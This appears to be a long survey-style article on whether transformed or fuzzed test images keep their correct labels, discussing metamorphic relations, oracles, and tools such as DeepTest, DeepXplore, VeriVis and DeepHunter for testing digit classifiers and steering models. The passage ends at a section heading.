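# Label preservation when test images for classifiers and driving models are transformed or mutated

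## What can go wrong when a test image is changed

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one class from a fixed list. A classifier for handwritten digits, for example, computes a confidence score for each of the ten digits and returns the digit with the highest score. A camera-based steering model takes a picture of the road and returns the angle at which the car should steer. Both are usually neural networks, which learn how to get from picture to answer from a large collection of images, each paired with its correct output, called its label. The label is a class, such as 6, for a picture of a digit, and a steering angle or some other action for a frame of driving video.

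Developers test a finished model on labelled images that were not used to train it, and count how often its output differs from the label. Labelled images cost money, and any set covers only a small part of what a camera will record on the road. Testers therefore make more images by rotating, brightening or adding fog to the ones they have. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) did this for steering models with a tool called DeepTest. In one experiment, they altered 1,000 road images in seven ways, at ten strengths each, to produce 70,000 new ones.

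None of the 70,000 images had its own label. Software testers call this the oracle problem. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define a test oracle as a procedure that separates a program's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour. The problem is to find one for the inputs at hand. When nothing else will work, a person has to serve as the oracle, but having someone check 70,000 images would save little money.

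Testers usually assume that the new image has the same label as the old one, and often it does. A handwritten 6 turned by 15 degrees is still a 6, and a classifier that returns anything else has failed. But if the 6 is turned by 180 degrees, most readers will see a 9. If the tester still lists "6" as the correct output, the test report will show a classifier that returns 9 as faulty.

### Seeds, transformations and test generators

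The upright 6 is the seed image, an image with a known label from which a tester makes a new one. Rotation is the transformation, an operation with one or more parameters (here, the angle) that turns the seed into a test image. Researchers who work on fuzzing, the practice of feeding programs large numbers of altered inputs, call this a "mutation". The parameter bound is the tester's limit on the strength of the transformation. Tian and colleagues rotated road images by 3 to 30 degrees in steps of 3, so their bound was 30 degrees.

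A test generator is a tool that produces altered or new images in search of inputs on which a model fails. Some generators simply work through a list of transformations and strengths. Others search, and the way they search makes changed labels more likely. The generator that Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) built for *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* starts from a seed that the classifier gets right. It makes a batch of slight variants, by altering the compressed code from which a generative model draws the image, and computes a score for each variant x:

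fitness(x) = (confidence in the seed's label) − (highest confidence in any other class)

The generator keeps the variants with the lowest scores, mixes and alters them again, and stops once a score falls below zero, because the classifier then prefers some other class. The score doesn't measure whether the picture still shows the original digit. If the alterations happen to turn a 5 into a 3, a good classifier's confidence in 5 will fall, which lowers the score, and the search will continue in that direction. The final image may reveal a weakness in the classifier, or it may just be a 3 that the classifier has labeled correctly.

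### Metamorphic relations

*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed that testers without labels check a program's outputs against one another. One example is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. On a large network, testers can't easily tell whether the answer is right. But the shortest paths from x to y and from y to x must be the same length, so testers can run the program in both directions, and if the lengths differ, the program has an error. Chen and colleagues add that this check does not work on a directed graph, a network with one-way links, because the lengths can differ even when the program is correct.

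A rule of this kind is a metamorphic relation. It states how a model's output should relate before and after a given transformation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, a study of steering models in artificial snow and rain, give the general form:

p(f_I(i)) = f_O(p(i)), for every input i

Here p is the correct program, f_I is the change to the input, and f_O is the change that should follow in the output. They illustrate it with the sine function. Since sin(−i) = −sin(i), flipping the sign of the input should flip the sign of the output, so f_O is a sign flip. Since sin(i + 2π) = sin(i), adding 2π to the input should leave the output as it was, so f_O changes nothing. When f_O changes nothing, the formula becomes p(f_I(i)) = p(i), and the rule is called an invariance relation. When f_O changes the output in a stated way, the rule is an equivariance relation. A tester who gives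 a new image the same label as its seed assumes invariance. For example, Zhang and colleagues assume that the same road should get about the same steering angle in rain as in sunshine.

The formula describes the correct program, which no tester has, so the tester checks whether an actual model obeys the same relation. A violation shows that the model has an error only if the relation holds for the correct program, because otherwise a flawless model would violate it too. For digits, the correct program returns whatever digit the image shows. Invariance holds when the 6 is rotated by 15 degrees but fails at 180 degrees, where the correct relation is an equivariance that changes the label from 6 to 9.

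Whether a transformation preserves labels depends on the images it is applied to. *No Routing Needed Between Capsules* (2020) points out that a 0 rotated by 180 degrees is still a 0, while a 2 looks more like a malformed 5. *Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020) dropped sideways shifts for photographs of house numbers, because an 8 pushed half out of the frame can look like a 3. Mirror reversal preserves the label in normal object classification but is unsafe for digits and text, according to *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022).

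In some fields, testers can check that the expected relation between the original and transformed cases holds before they rely on it. *Solver-Admitted Metamorphic Testing of Learned Network Optimization Surrogates* (2026) describes tests of learned models that stand in for optimisation software. A reference solver solves both the original and the transformed problem, and the test counts only if the two solutions fit the relation. For images of digits and roads, the closest equivalent to a reference solver is a person checking the images.

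### Validity, realism and label preservation

A changed image can be invalid, look unrealistic, or no longer match its original label, and it can have one of these problems without another.

Validity is the property that people can recognise the image as belonging to the task at all. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if "a human can confidently assign a label taken from the input domain". Ordinary software can turn bad inputs away: a square-root function can raise an error when it receives a negative number. A neural network accepts any image of the right size. Give an animal classifier a photograph of a car and it will return an animal. The photograph is as realistic as one could wish, and it is invalid. (Label preservation does not come up here, because a car has no label on a list of animals.)

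Realism is how much an image looks like a real one. Riccio and Tonella mention a digitally modified image of a dog that looks extremely unrealistic but that people still recognise. Such an image is valid and keeps its label, although it is no longer realistic. However, another paper co-written by Riccio, *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl et al., 2026), holds that cartoon-like images are arguably not valid test inputs even when the object in them is identifiable, which makes realism a part of validity. Realism also matters in practice when testing driving models. Zhang and colleagues object that DeepTest makes rain by drawing lines over a photograph, whereas real rain tends to wet the camera and blur the picture. When a steering model fails on such an image, it is hard to tell whether the fault lies in the model or the test.

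Label preservation means that the changed image has the same correct output as its seed. It can fail even when nothing else is wrong with the image. Riccio and Tonella ran a generator called Sinvad on photographs of house numbers, with 5 as the expected digit. It produced images that looked like real house numbers, but people read one of them as a 1.

Maryam and colleagues show three handwritten-digit images for which a classifier's output did not match the expected label. People read one as a 9, which was the expected label. Another is a clear digit, but no longer the expected one. The third is not a digit. Only the first is a real failure, but a generator that counts every mismatch as a misclassification would count three.

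Tian and colleagues note that a road image seldom has a single correct output for a steering model, because a car can usually drive safely at slightly different angles. They add that if the image is rotated by 30 degrees, it is hard to define the correct steering angle automatically without knowing what the image contains.

### Four outcomes

Suppose that the classifier gets the upright 6 right. After the rotation the label has either survived or changed, and so has the output.

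| | Output stays 6 | Output changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Label kept** (15 degrees, still a 6) | Correct pass | True failure: the model returns, say, 0 |
| **Label changed** (180 degrees, now a 9) | Missed failure: the model wrongly sticks to 6 | False alarm: the model returns 9 |

A tester who assumes invariance can tell which column of this table a result belongs in, but not which row. The tester therefore reports every result in the right column as a failure and passes every result in the left. In the terms used by Barr and colleagues, an oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. A missed failure violates soundness, and a false alarm violates completeness. Barr and colleagues write that, in general, no oracle can avoid both.

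The table leaves out the case where the label and the output both change but the output is still wrong. For example, the model might return 4 for the upside-down 6, which should now be labeled 9. The test correctly reports a failure but lists the expected output as 6 instead of 9. A reported failure is a false alarm only if the model's output is acceptable for the changed image.

Missed failures do not appear in test reports, which may be why they attract less attention. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) define them formally in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Let O(x) be the true label of image x, or a "garbage class" if people cannot label x, and let f(x) be the classifier's output. Suppose we change a correctly classified x slightly to x′. In the familiar kind of adversarial example, f(x′) ≠ f(x), and everybody assumes that O(x′)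 = O(x). In the kind defined here, f(x′) = f(x) although O(x′) is now a different class, and not the garbage class. Tramèr and colleagues turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, and excessively invariant models still returned 3. They also found that defences against the familiar kind made models more vulnerable to this one.

False alarms waste testers' time, and they can also make the model worse. Developers often add failing images to the training data so that the next version of the model will get them right. If one of those images is an upside-down 6 still labeled 6, the model learns to return 6 for what people see as a 9.

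*Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency* (2021) measures how consistently classifiers label a digit when it is upright and when it is upside down, and counts agreement as success for all ten digits. For 6 and 9, agreement dropped by only 2 to 3 percent. The paper suggests that the network relies on features that people find harder to pick up. This is plausible, because an upside-down 6 still carries traces of the original digit. In *Self-supervised Label Augmentation via Input Transformations* (2019), a simple linear classifier separating rotated 6s from rotated 9s got 13 percent wrong, while guessing between two equally common digits would get 50 percent wrong. Counting agreement as success is right if the label is the digit the writer meant. But if the label is the digit a reader sees, most of those successes for 6 and 9 are failures that the test missed. Riccio and Tonella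 and Tramèr and colleagues both favor the reader's label.

The 6 at 90 degrees is harder to label. A quarter turn makes it a 6 or a 9, depending on the direction, and nothing in the image shows which way is up. People may well disagree on whether it is a 6, a 9 or no digit at all. If nobody can label it with confidence, it is invalid under Riccio and Tonella's definition and belongs in the garbage class of Tramèr and colleagues. It then does not belong in the table, because there is no agreed label to check the output against. Weissl and colleagues asked people whether the original class was present in an image and let them answer "Unsure". They treat many such answers as a sign that the images may lie outside the task.

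Testers have several ways to know the correct output for a changed image. The simplest is to keep the change small, so that a 6 never turns far enough to become a 9. Tian and colleagues also report a failure only when the steering angle is off by more than a set amount. Another way is to work out the new output, and expect a 9 from an upside-down 6. Testers can also measure how far an image can change before people begin to make mistakes on it, and set the parameter bound at that point. Some rely on an image-similarity score, which is meant to measure how alike two images are. Others use a trained model, such as the network in *DeepNaqqal* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026), which learns from human verdicts which images are valid.

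## The view that a small enough change keeps the correct answer

The simplest way to know the correct output for a changed image is to make the change so small that the label cannot change. Riccio and Tonella describe most test generators as doing this, altering the seed slightly and keeping its label.

It is hard to dispute that a slight change to an image keeps its correct answer. *Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Gao, Saha and colleagues, 2020) shows a German traffic sign that a network classifies correctly until the image is rotated by one degree. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) shows a road on which a steering model correctly turns left. Given a slightly darker copy of the same picture, the model turns right and hits the guardrail, which is clearly wrong without asking drivers to judge it.

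Bounding also takes little human work, because a computer makes the images and compares the outputs, and no one has to label anything. Two teams that use the same seeds and parameter values get the same test, and a developer can run it again on the next version of the model.

The tester has to decide how small a change must be. Rotating a 6 by one degree keeps its label correct, but rotating it by 180 degrees turns it into a 9, so the limit has to be somewhere in between. The limit can also be too low. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, object that methods confined to changes people can hardly see leave out much of what happens to a camera in the real world. People recognise a car through frost, and they would want a vision system to do the same.

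### DeepXplore: models that check one another

DeepXplore, from 2017, takes several models trained for the same task (three in each experiment) and an image that all of them put in the same class, c. It picks one of the models, j, at random and alters the image to raise this score:

score(x) = Σ F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ · F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ · f_n(x), summing over every model k other than j

F_k(x)[c] is model k's confidence that the image belongs to class c. The first term keeps the other models predicting c, and the second pushes model j away from c. The last term, f_n(x), is the output of a neuron that no test has yet activated. Including it increases neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test image activates. The two λs set the weight of each aim. DeepXplore computes the gradient, which gives the pixel changes that raise the score fastest, takes a step in that direction,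 and repeats until model j disagrees with the others.

Following the unmodified gradient would change each pixel differently, and the result might look like nothing a camera could record. Pei and colleagues therefore edit the gradient before each step, using three kinds of constraint. The first imitates a change in lighting by making every pixel brighter or darker by the same amount, depending on the average of the gradient. The second changes only one small rectangle, as if something had blocked part of the lens. The third only darkens tiny squares, to imitate dirt.

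These constraints restrict the kind of change more than its size. The rectangles are small, but the published algorithm keeps changing the image until the models disagree. Its only limit on brightness is that pixel values must stay between 0 and 255, so a road at dusk could end up almost black.

DeepXplore depends less on a tight bound than this suggests, because it doesn't use the seed's label. If one steering model turns left where two others turn right, at least one of them is probably wrong, whatever the correct angle is. With 2,000 seeds per task, DeepXplore found 827 to 1,968 disagreements for each digit classifier and 1,720 to 1,930 for each steering model.

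When a transformation changes an image's class, checking whether classifiers disagree works better than assuming the image keeps its seed's label. Suppose a patch turns a 6 into what people would read as an 8, and two classifiers still return 6 while a third returns 8. A tester who relies on the seed's label will blame the third classifier, the only one that is right, while a tester who relies on disagreement will correctly conclude that at least one classifier is wrong.

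Disagreement among models doesn't show which one is wrong. To label the images they had found for retraining their digit classifiers, Pei and colleagues took a majority vote among the models, assuming that the majority was more likely to be right. But the search deliberately changes one model's prediction while keeping the others at the original class. With three models, the vote will therefore tend to return the original label even if the image now shows a different digit. If a 6 has become an 8 and only the third classifier labels it an 8, retraining on the vote would teach that classifier to call it a 6. Still, the labels can't have been too bad overall, since adding 100 such images to the training data improved accuracy by 1 to 3 percent more than adding random or adversarial ones did.

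Checking for errors by comparing models has other gaps. Models may disagree about an unrecognisable image, which has no right answer. The comparison also misses any mistake the models share. Nearly identical models have few disagreements to find, and DeepXplore found none within 1,000 steps for two digit classifiers whose training sets differed by a single image. Riccio and Tonella also doubt that tools of this type reveal much about ordinary use. They write that few things in the field other than a malfunctioning camera would corrupt an image in these ways, so they consider such tools more relevant to security testing.

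### VeriVis: every image inside the bound

The same four researchers also built VeriVis, a tool that tests every image a transformation can produce within a given range, rather than searching (*Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017).

VeriVis can check every rotation between −2 and 2 degrees, even though that range contains infinitely many angles, because pixels sit on a grid and take whole-number values from 0 to 255. After rounding, two angles that differ by a tiny amount usually give exactly the same image. VeriVis groups the angles that give the same image and tests one from each group. For an image of 299 by 299 pixels, there are at most 95,496 cases in this range, or about 24,000 per degree. The number depends on the size of the image, not on its content or the model's complexity. For many common transformations, it grows no faster than the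 cube of the image size.

Pei and colleagues call a model f locally safe for an image x if

P(f(T(x; c))) holds for every c in C

where T is the transformation, C is the range of permitted parameter values, and P is some check on the output. For classifiers, the check is that the class returned for the changed image is among the k classes that the model ranked highest for the original. With k = 1, this is an invariance relation, and the tester needs no labels at all.

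VeriVis was applied to fifteen systems, including image-recognition services from Google, Microsoft and Amazon whose inner workings were hidden. On average, it could show for 31.7 percent of the test images that no violation existed anywhere in the range. Ordinary testing can't show this, because a tester who tries only whole degrees of rotation would miss a failure at 1.37 degrees.

VeriVis can guarantee only that a classifier returns the same class throughout a range of transformations. Whether the class should stay the same depends on the range. If the range includes rotating a 6 by 180 degrees, VeriVis would certify a classifier that wrongly continues to output 6 and report violations for one that correctly switches to 9.

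No one could look through 95,496 images for each seed. For rotation, it would probably be enough to check the two ends of the range. If a digit is still a 6 at −2 and 2 degrees, it should also be a 6 at every angle in between. This works for any transformation whose effect grows steadily with a single parameter. The check still has to be repeated for other seeds, which limits how much work it saves, because the same change can affect different images differently. Hu and colleagues note, for example, that brightening makes objects harder to see in a bright picture and easier to see in a dark one.

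### DeepHunter: a limit on the pixels

*DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2019) applied fuzzing, a method that security researchers use on ordinary software, to neural networks. Its fuzzer keeps a queue of images, picks one, and makes mutants of it. If the model's predictions for a mutant and the original differ, the fuzzer saves the mutant as a failed test. If the prediction stays the same but the mutant increases coverage, the mutant joins the queue, and the fuzzer may later mutate it again.

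The shorter tool paper, *Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Xie, Chen and colleagues), assumes that O(x′) = O(x) for every mutant x′ of x, where O gives the correct output. To make this hold, DeepHunter divides its eight mutations into two groups. Contrast, brightness, blur and noise change pixel values, while translation, scaling, shearing and rotation are affine transformations, which move pixels. The fuzzer may apply pixel-value changes to the same image repeatedly, but it may apply an affine change only once. Xie and colleagues base this rule on their experience that repeated affine changes tend to produce invalid images.

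Pixel changes need some other limit. MindSpore, Huawei's machine-learning framework, includes a fuzzer that cites DeepHunter as its reference, and a comment in its source code spells out a two-part rule. With the values set in the code, the rule accepts a mutant if

L₀ < 0.02 · n, or L∞ < 0.2 · 255

L₀ is the number of pixel values that differ from the seed, n is the total number of pixel values, and L∞ is the largest single difference. A mutant therefore passes if fewer than 2 percent of its values have changed, by any amount, or if every change is less than 51 on the scale from 0 to 255. The standard handwritten digits measure 28 by 28 pixels, so the first condition allows arbitrary changes to up to 15 of the 784 pixels. Tramèr and colleagues needed to change only 20 pixels to turn a 3 into a 5.

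The rule suits changes in brightness and noise better than movement. Shifting a white digit on a black background by one pixel doesn't change its label, but dozens of pixels along the edges of the strokes change from 0 to 255 or from 255 to 0, so the shifted digit fails both parts of the rule. Affine changes need their own rule because a limit on pixel differences can't separate harmless shifts from harmful scribbles.

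The code in release 1.5 of MindSpore swaps the two limits given in its own comment. If more than 2 percent of the values have changed, it accepts any difference below 256, which covers every possible difference. If 2 percent or fewer have changed, it accepts only differences below 51. It therefore rejects a mutant with a few bold dots but accepts one in which the whole image has been repainted. It also accepts ordinary shifts and rotations, though the rule in the comment would reject most of them.

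Xie and colleagues report that up to 98 percent of the mutants made under DeepHunter's rules were valid and kept the meaning of the seed. Even at this best-case rate, many of the reported failures can be false alarms, because the fuzzer reports only the mutants on which the prediction changes. Suppose the correct label has changed in 20 of 1,000 mutants. A classifier that gets 97 percent of the other 980 right will produce about 29 true failures. If it also classifies the 20 changed images correctly, the fuzzer will report about 49 failures, and 20 of them will be false alarms.

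### Drift under repeated mutation

Several changes can add up to a large one even when each is within the allowed limit. For example, if a fuzzer may rotate an image by at most 30 degrees at a time and puts each result back in the queue, six rotations in the same direction turn a 6 into a 9. DeepHunter prevents this by allowing only one affine change per image.

Pixel changes can accumulate in the same way if the fuzzer compares each mutant only with its immediate parent. MindSpore's fuzzer does this and passes the original label from parent to child. Even if the code enforced the rule in its comment, six steps of at most 50 each could turn a black pixel white. If one step could alter 15 pixels of a digit, two steps could alter 30.

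In one example from the developers' gallery of DeepHunter results, a handwritten 3 goes through 14 rounds of mutation and gradually collects dots around it, until the dots form something like a dotted rectangle or, as the developers put it, a zero. The classifier got every intermediate image right and failed on the last. The developers present this as an advantage of guided fuzzing, since random mutation would hardly ever find such an image. The test is unusual, but a person who saw only the final image might well hesitate between a 3 in a frame and a 0 with something inside it, and 3 is still the only answer counted as correct.

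The cleanest way to stop repeated changes from adding up is to go back to the original image every time. SENSEI, a tool by Gao and colleagues that alters images for training, does this by storing a list of parameter values, such as "rotate by 1 degree, shift by 2 pixels, shear by −0.15", as the starting point for the next change, instead of the changed image. To make a new variant, it changes one value or combines parts of two lists, checks that every value is within its range, and applies the whole list to the original image. The rotation therefore never exceeds 30 degrees, however many generations the search runs for.

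This does not limit the combination, so a picture can be rotated, shifted, sheared, enlarged, darkened and faded all at once, with each change at the edge of its range. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that variants made with all six transformations look less like the originals than variants made with three. They also left photographs of faces out of the six-transformation tests because faces are very sensitive to colour changes.

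The extremes matter because SENSEI searches for the variant of each training image on which the network has the highest loss, meaning the one where its output is furthest from the expected label. As with the digit generator that Maryam and colleagues built, the search will tend to move toward any part of the range that changes the label. Gao and colleagues also count an image as robustly classified only if the network gets every tested variant right, so one variant with a changed label is enough for the image to fail.

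On this measure, networks that averaged 91.6 percent on ordinary test images scored 4.8 percent under rotation, translation and shear. Training with SENSEI raised that to 79.9 percent. Since the networks could learn to return the old label for so many images, they presumably learned something real about rotated signs and shirts, and most of the labels were probably right. But we can't tell from these figures how many of the remaining failures were on images for which people would not accept the old label.

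### Fuzzers in 2025 and 2026

DeepHunter has stayed in use longer than most tools of its generation. Mzoughi (2025) chose it as one of four leading test generators to compare in a thesis, and *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) introduces a fuzzer built on a modified version of it. That fuzzer starts from every test image that the model gets right, whereas earlier fuzzers started from a random selection.

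Vekariya and colleagues also dropped the limit on pixel differences. Their fuzzer changes brightness and contrast and adds fog, rain, motion blur and zoom blur. Fog alters nearly every pixel, often by a lot, so a strict limit would reject most foggy images. They argue that such limits belong to research on adversarial attacks, where the goal is to fool a model with a change people won't notice. They want to know how a model performs in different weather, and chose transformations that researchers commonly use to test vision systems for driving.

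This fixes a fault in the older rule, which had little to do with what happens in front of a camera. It also removes the rule's only limit on the total amount of change, so the limit is now whatever fog strength the tester chooses.

Retraining on the failing images raised accuracy on unseen fuzzed images by an average of 77.5 percentage points and lowered accuracy on the original test images by only 0.4 points. This is good evidence that the models learned to handle the altered images as the testers intended, but weaker evidence that the labels were right. The unseen fuzzed images also inherit their labels from seeds, so a model that had learned to repeat the fuzzer's labelling mistakes would score as correct on them.

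### Where the limits come from

Published limits differ widely, even for the same transformation. For contrast, Gao and colleagues multiply pixel values by 0.8 to 1.2, while the suggested range in the documentation for MindSpore's *mindarmour.natural_robustness.transform.image* is 0.2 to 2. A factor of 0.2 shrinks the range from black to white to a fifth and lowers the value of a white pixel by 204, four times the largest change that the rule in MindSpore's fuzzer was meant to allow across an image. According to the documentation, an automatic setting, off by default, chooses values that preserve the meaning of the image.

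| Change | Source | Limit | Basis for the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Gao and colleagues, SENSEI | −30 to 30 degrees | Resemblance to natural images; ranges partly copied from earlier work |
| Rotation | Pei and colleagues, VeriVis | −2 to 2 degrees | Worked example of the method |
| Rotation, translation | Xie and colleagues, DeepHunter | One affine change per image | The developers' experience |
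| Translation | Gao and colleagues, SENSEI | Up to 10% of image size | As for rotation |
| Brightness | Pei and colleagues, DeepXplore | Same change to every pixel, within 0 to 255 | Operating conditions: what a camera could record |
| Brightness | Gao and colleagues, SENSEI | −32 to 32 per pixel | As for rotation |
| Contrast | Gao and colleagues, SENSEI | Factor of 0.8 to 1.2 | As for rotation |
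| Contrast | MindSpore | Factor of 0.2 to 2 | No reason stated |
| Brightness, contrast, blur, noise | MindSpore, rule in the code comment | Under 2% of values changed, or none by 51 or more | Limit on pixel differences |
| Motion blur, zoom blur | Vekariya and colleagues, FuzzInsight | No limit on pixel differences | Operating conditions: weather, light and sensor faults |

Whether a copied range preserves the correct label depends on the new images. Gao and colleagues say that they follow Engstrom and colleagues where applicable, and they use the same ranges for traffic signs, clothes, everyday objects, house numbers and faces. Rotating an image of a shirt by 30 degrees doesn't change its label, but Tian and colleagues noted that the correct steering angle is no longer obvious when a road image is rotated that far.

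Limits based on experience or on inspecting the results may well be sensible. A fuzzer's developers see thousands of its images, and DeepHunter's rule about affine changes is easy to defend. But other testers can't tell from "our experience" how many images the developers inspected or how they distinguished odd images from invalid ones, so they have little basis for applying the same limits to a new set of images.

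A limit on pixel differences is exact, and anyone can check it. But it only restricts how much the image changes, and the tester needs to know whether the correct label is still the same. A one-pixel shift, for example, can produce a large pixel difference without changing the label.

The best reason to choose one transformation over another is that it matches the conditions in which the system is expected to operate. If a car will drive in fog, its developers should test it in fog, and Vekariya and colleagues are right to prefer this to an arbitrary number. The argument works better for traffic signs than for the handwritten digits they also used as seeds. But a condition that occurs on the road can still change the correct label. Real fog can hide a sign completely, and a driver who can see only twenty metres ahead should not drive as if the road were clear.

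## The view that a tolerance on the output is enough

A tester who limits the change to an image must still decide how much change in the output to accept. This hardly matters for a classifier, because the class either stays the same or changes. But a steering model returns a number, which nearly always changes slightly when the image does. If a tester literally applied Zhang and colleagues' equation for metamorphic relations, a change of a hundredth of a degree in the steering angle after brightening a road image would count as an error.

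Some testers therefore keep the seed's label as the expected output but accept any output close enough to it. They hope the tolerance will also cover cases where the correct steering angle has changed slightly. DeepTest is the standard example, and it shows how much the results depend on the size of the tolerance.

### How DeepTest decides what to report

Tian and colleagues tested three models from a Udacity competition in which models had to predict a human driver's steering angle from camera images. Rambo, which came second, merges the outputs of three networks and uses the differences between consecutive frames as input. Chauffeur, which came third, uses one network to extract features from each frame and another to predict the angle from the last 100 frames. Epoch, which came sixth, is a single network. No trained version of it was public, so Tian and colleagues trained it themselves.

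Tian and colleagues gave their seven simple transformations these ranges:

| Transformation | Range |
|---|---|
| Translation | 10 to 100 pixels, both sideways and down |
| Scaling | 1.5 to 6 times |
| Horizontal shear | Factor of −1.0 to −0.1 |
| Rotation | 3 to 30 degrees |
| Contrast | Pixel values multiplied by 1.2 to 3.0 |
| Brightness | 10 to 100 added to pixel values |
| Blur | Ten settings of four filters |

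They also added fog and rain with image filters and ran a guided search that combined transformations and kept the images that activated new neurons.

Some of these ranges are wide. The frames are 640 pixels across, so the largest translation moves the road by almost a sixth of the picture's width. Du, Guo and Simpson (2019), in *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition*, adjusted the steering label to match when they shifted frames from the same competition to make training data. Oinar and Kim (2022), in *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction*, report that models trained on frames shifted sideways by 30 to 60 pixels tended to return an angle close to zero for every image, while shifts of 5 to 10 pixels did not have this effect. A mismatch between the old label and a strongly shifted frame could explain this result, although such frames may also be harder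 to learn from.

Other ranges are narrower than they look. In ARiSE-Lab's *DeepTest*, the code published with the paper, the Chauffeur script enlarges a frame and then shrinks it to the model's fixed input size, which more or less undoes the enlargement. The Epoch script cuts 200 rows of pixels off the top of the enlarged frame before shrinking it. This removes 42 percent of a normal frame but only 7 percent of one enlarged six times, so Epoch's input contains much more sky. DeepTest reported ten scaling failures for Epoch and none for Chauffeur.

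To decide whether an output is acceptable, Tian and colleagues use this relation:

(θ̂ − θ_t)² ≤ λ · MSE_orig

θ̂ is the angle at which the human driver steered in the seed image, and θ_t is the model's output for the changed image. MSE_orig is the model's mean squared error on the original images: the gap between output and human label, squared and then averaged. The tester chooses λ. With λ = 5, the squared gap on a changed image may be up to five times the average squared gap on unchanged ones.

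DeepTest's relation compares the model's output with a human label, unlike an invariance relation, so it needs labelled seeds. It can also report a failure that the transformation did not cause. For example, if a model steers badly on a seed and equally badly on ten brighter copies, all ten copies can violate the relation.

The tolerance also grows with the model's own error. Tian and colleagues measured an error of 0.10 for Epoch and 0.05 for Rambo, so DeepTest accepts larger gaps from Epoch than from Rambo on the same road. When λ = 5, no model can violate the relation on more than a fifth of its original images, however badly it steers. If more than a fifth of the squared gaps were over five times the average, the average would have to be higher than it is.

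A second filter is meant to remove transformations that change the correct angle. For each transformation and setting, such as rotation by 30 degrees, DeepTest computes the model's mean squared error on all the changed images and reports failures only if

|MSE_(trans,param) − MSE_org| ≤ ε

If rotating the images by 30 degrees changes the correct steering angle in most of them, the outputs should move away from the old labels, the error should rise by more than ε, and DeepTest will report nothing for that rotation.

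### The tolerance in degrees

λ = 5 does not tell a driver much. According to Tian and colleagues, the car's wheels turn by at most 25 degrees to either side, and the labels are angles divided by 25, so that 1 stands for 25 degrees. They list a mean squared error of 0.06 for Chauffeur. The largest acceptable gap at λ = 5 is then √(5 × 0.06) ≈ 0.55, or 13.7 degrees. On a straight road, a model could turn the wheels more than halfway to their limit and still pass.

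However, the 0.06 that Tian and colleagues list as Rambo's reported "MSE" is almost certainly a root mean squared error. Du and colleagues explain that Udacity ranked the models by this measure, and Oinar and Kim give Rambo's score as 0.056. Tian and colleagues' scripts for measuring accuracy compute the error in a function named calc_rmse, take the square root, and print the result as "mse".

The true mean squared error is therefore about 0.06² = 0.0036. With that value, the relation gives a tolerance of √(5 × 0.0036) ≈ 0.134, or 3.4 degrees. Tian and colleagues used this tolerance if they computed MSE_orig by their own formula, but it was 13.7 degrees if they used the number in their table. The accuracy scripts don't show which they used to count failures.

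The two tolerances would make very different tests. Du and colleagues found that always predicting an angle of 0 gives a root mean squared error of 0.2076 on the competition's test images, so at most 14 percent of the labels can be more than 0.55 from zero. On at least 85 percent of those images, the wider tolerance would accept a program that ignored the camera and always drove straight ahead. The narrower tolerance is smaller than a typical label, so it should catch such a program on many bends.

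The conversion to degrees is also doubtful. ARiSE-Lab's scripts read the logged steering_wheel_angle without dividing it by 25. ROS's *SteeringReport*, a message definition for software that controls cars, has a field of the same name in radians. *AutoMT* (2025), a system for testing driving models, also uses radians for a dataset that includes Udacity's. If the logged angles are in radians, the two tolerances would be 31.4 and 7.7 degrees at the steering wheel, since one radian is about 57.3 degrees. The steering wheel in an ordinary car turns roughly 15 degrees for each degree at the front wheels, so the tolerances there would be about 2 degrees and half a degree.

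The same setting, λ = 5, could allow a deviation of half a degree, which may be harmless on most roads, or one of 13.7 degrees, which would quickly take a car out of its lane.

### How the number of failures depends on λ

The number of failures depends heavily on λ. The table gives Tian and colleagues' results across all three models, with ε = 0.03 for the simple transformations. The tolerances in degrees use the paper's scale and are for a model with a reported error of 0.06.

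| λ | Tolerance if 0.06 is the mean squared error | Tolerance if 0.06 is its root | Simple | Guided search | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1° | 1.5° | 23,391 | 1,148 | 6,133 | 9,018 |
| 3 | 10.6° | 2.6° | 2,414 | 930 | 1,483 | 5,452 |
| 5 | 13.7° | 3.4° | 330 | 820 | 741 | 4,448 |
| 7 | 16.2° | 4.0° | 89 | 721 | 287 | 3,732 |
| 10 | 19.4° | 4.7° | 3 | 597 | 63 | 2,801 |

For simple transformations, a tester can report more than 20,000 failures or almost none by changing only the tolerance λ, which is set as a multiple of the model's usual error. Raising λ from 4 to 5 cuts the count from 965 to 330. Most of these reported failures are moderate deviations, and whether they are errors depends on how far a car can safely deviate. λ doesn't measure that, because it has no connection to the width of the lane.

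The fog results are much less sensitive to the tolerance. Almost a third of the failures at λ = 1 remain at λ = 10, so on thousands of foggy frames the output was far from the human driver's angle. Rambo accounts for 4,112 of the 4,448 fog failures at λ = 5. It may have done so badly because it works from differences between frames, which fog makes fainter. The choice of tolerance would not explain these failures, though one can still ask whether fog changes the right driving decision.

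Retraining offers some further support. Tian and colleagues retrained Epoch on two thirds of the foggy and rainy frames, and its error on the remaining third fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. The frames must still have shown enough of the road for a network to work out the driver's steering angle. But Tian and colleagues picked the training frames at random from one recording, so most test frames probably had near-identical neighbours among them, and the improvement may exaggerate what Epoch learned.

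### The 130 false alarms

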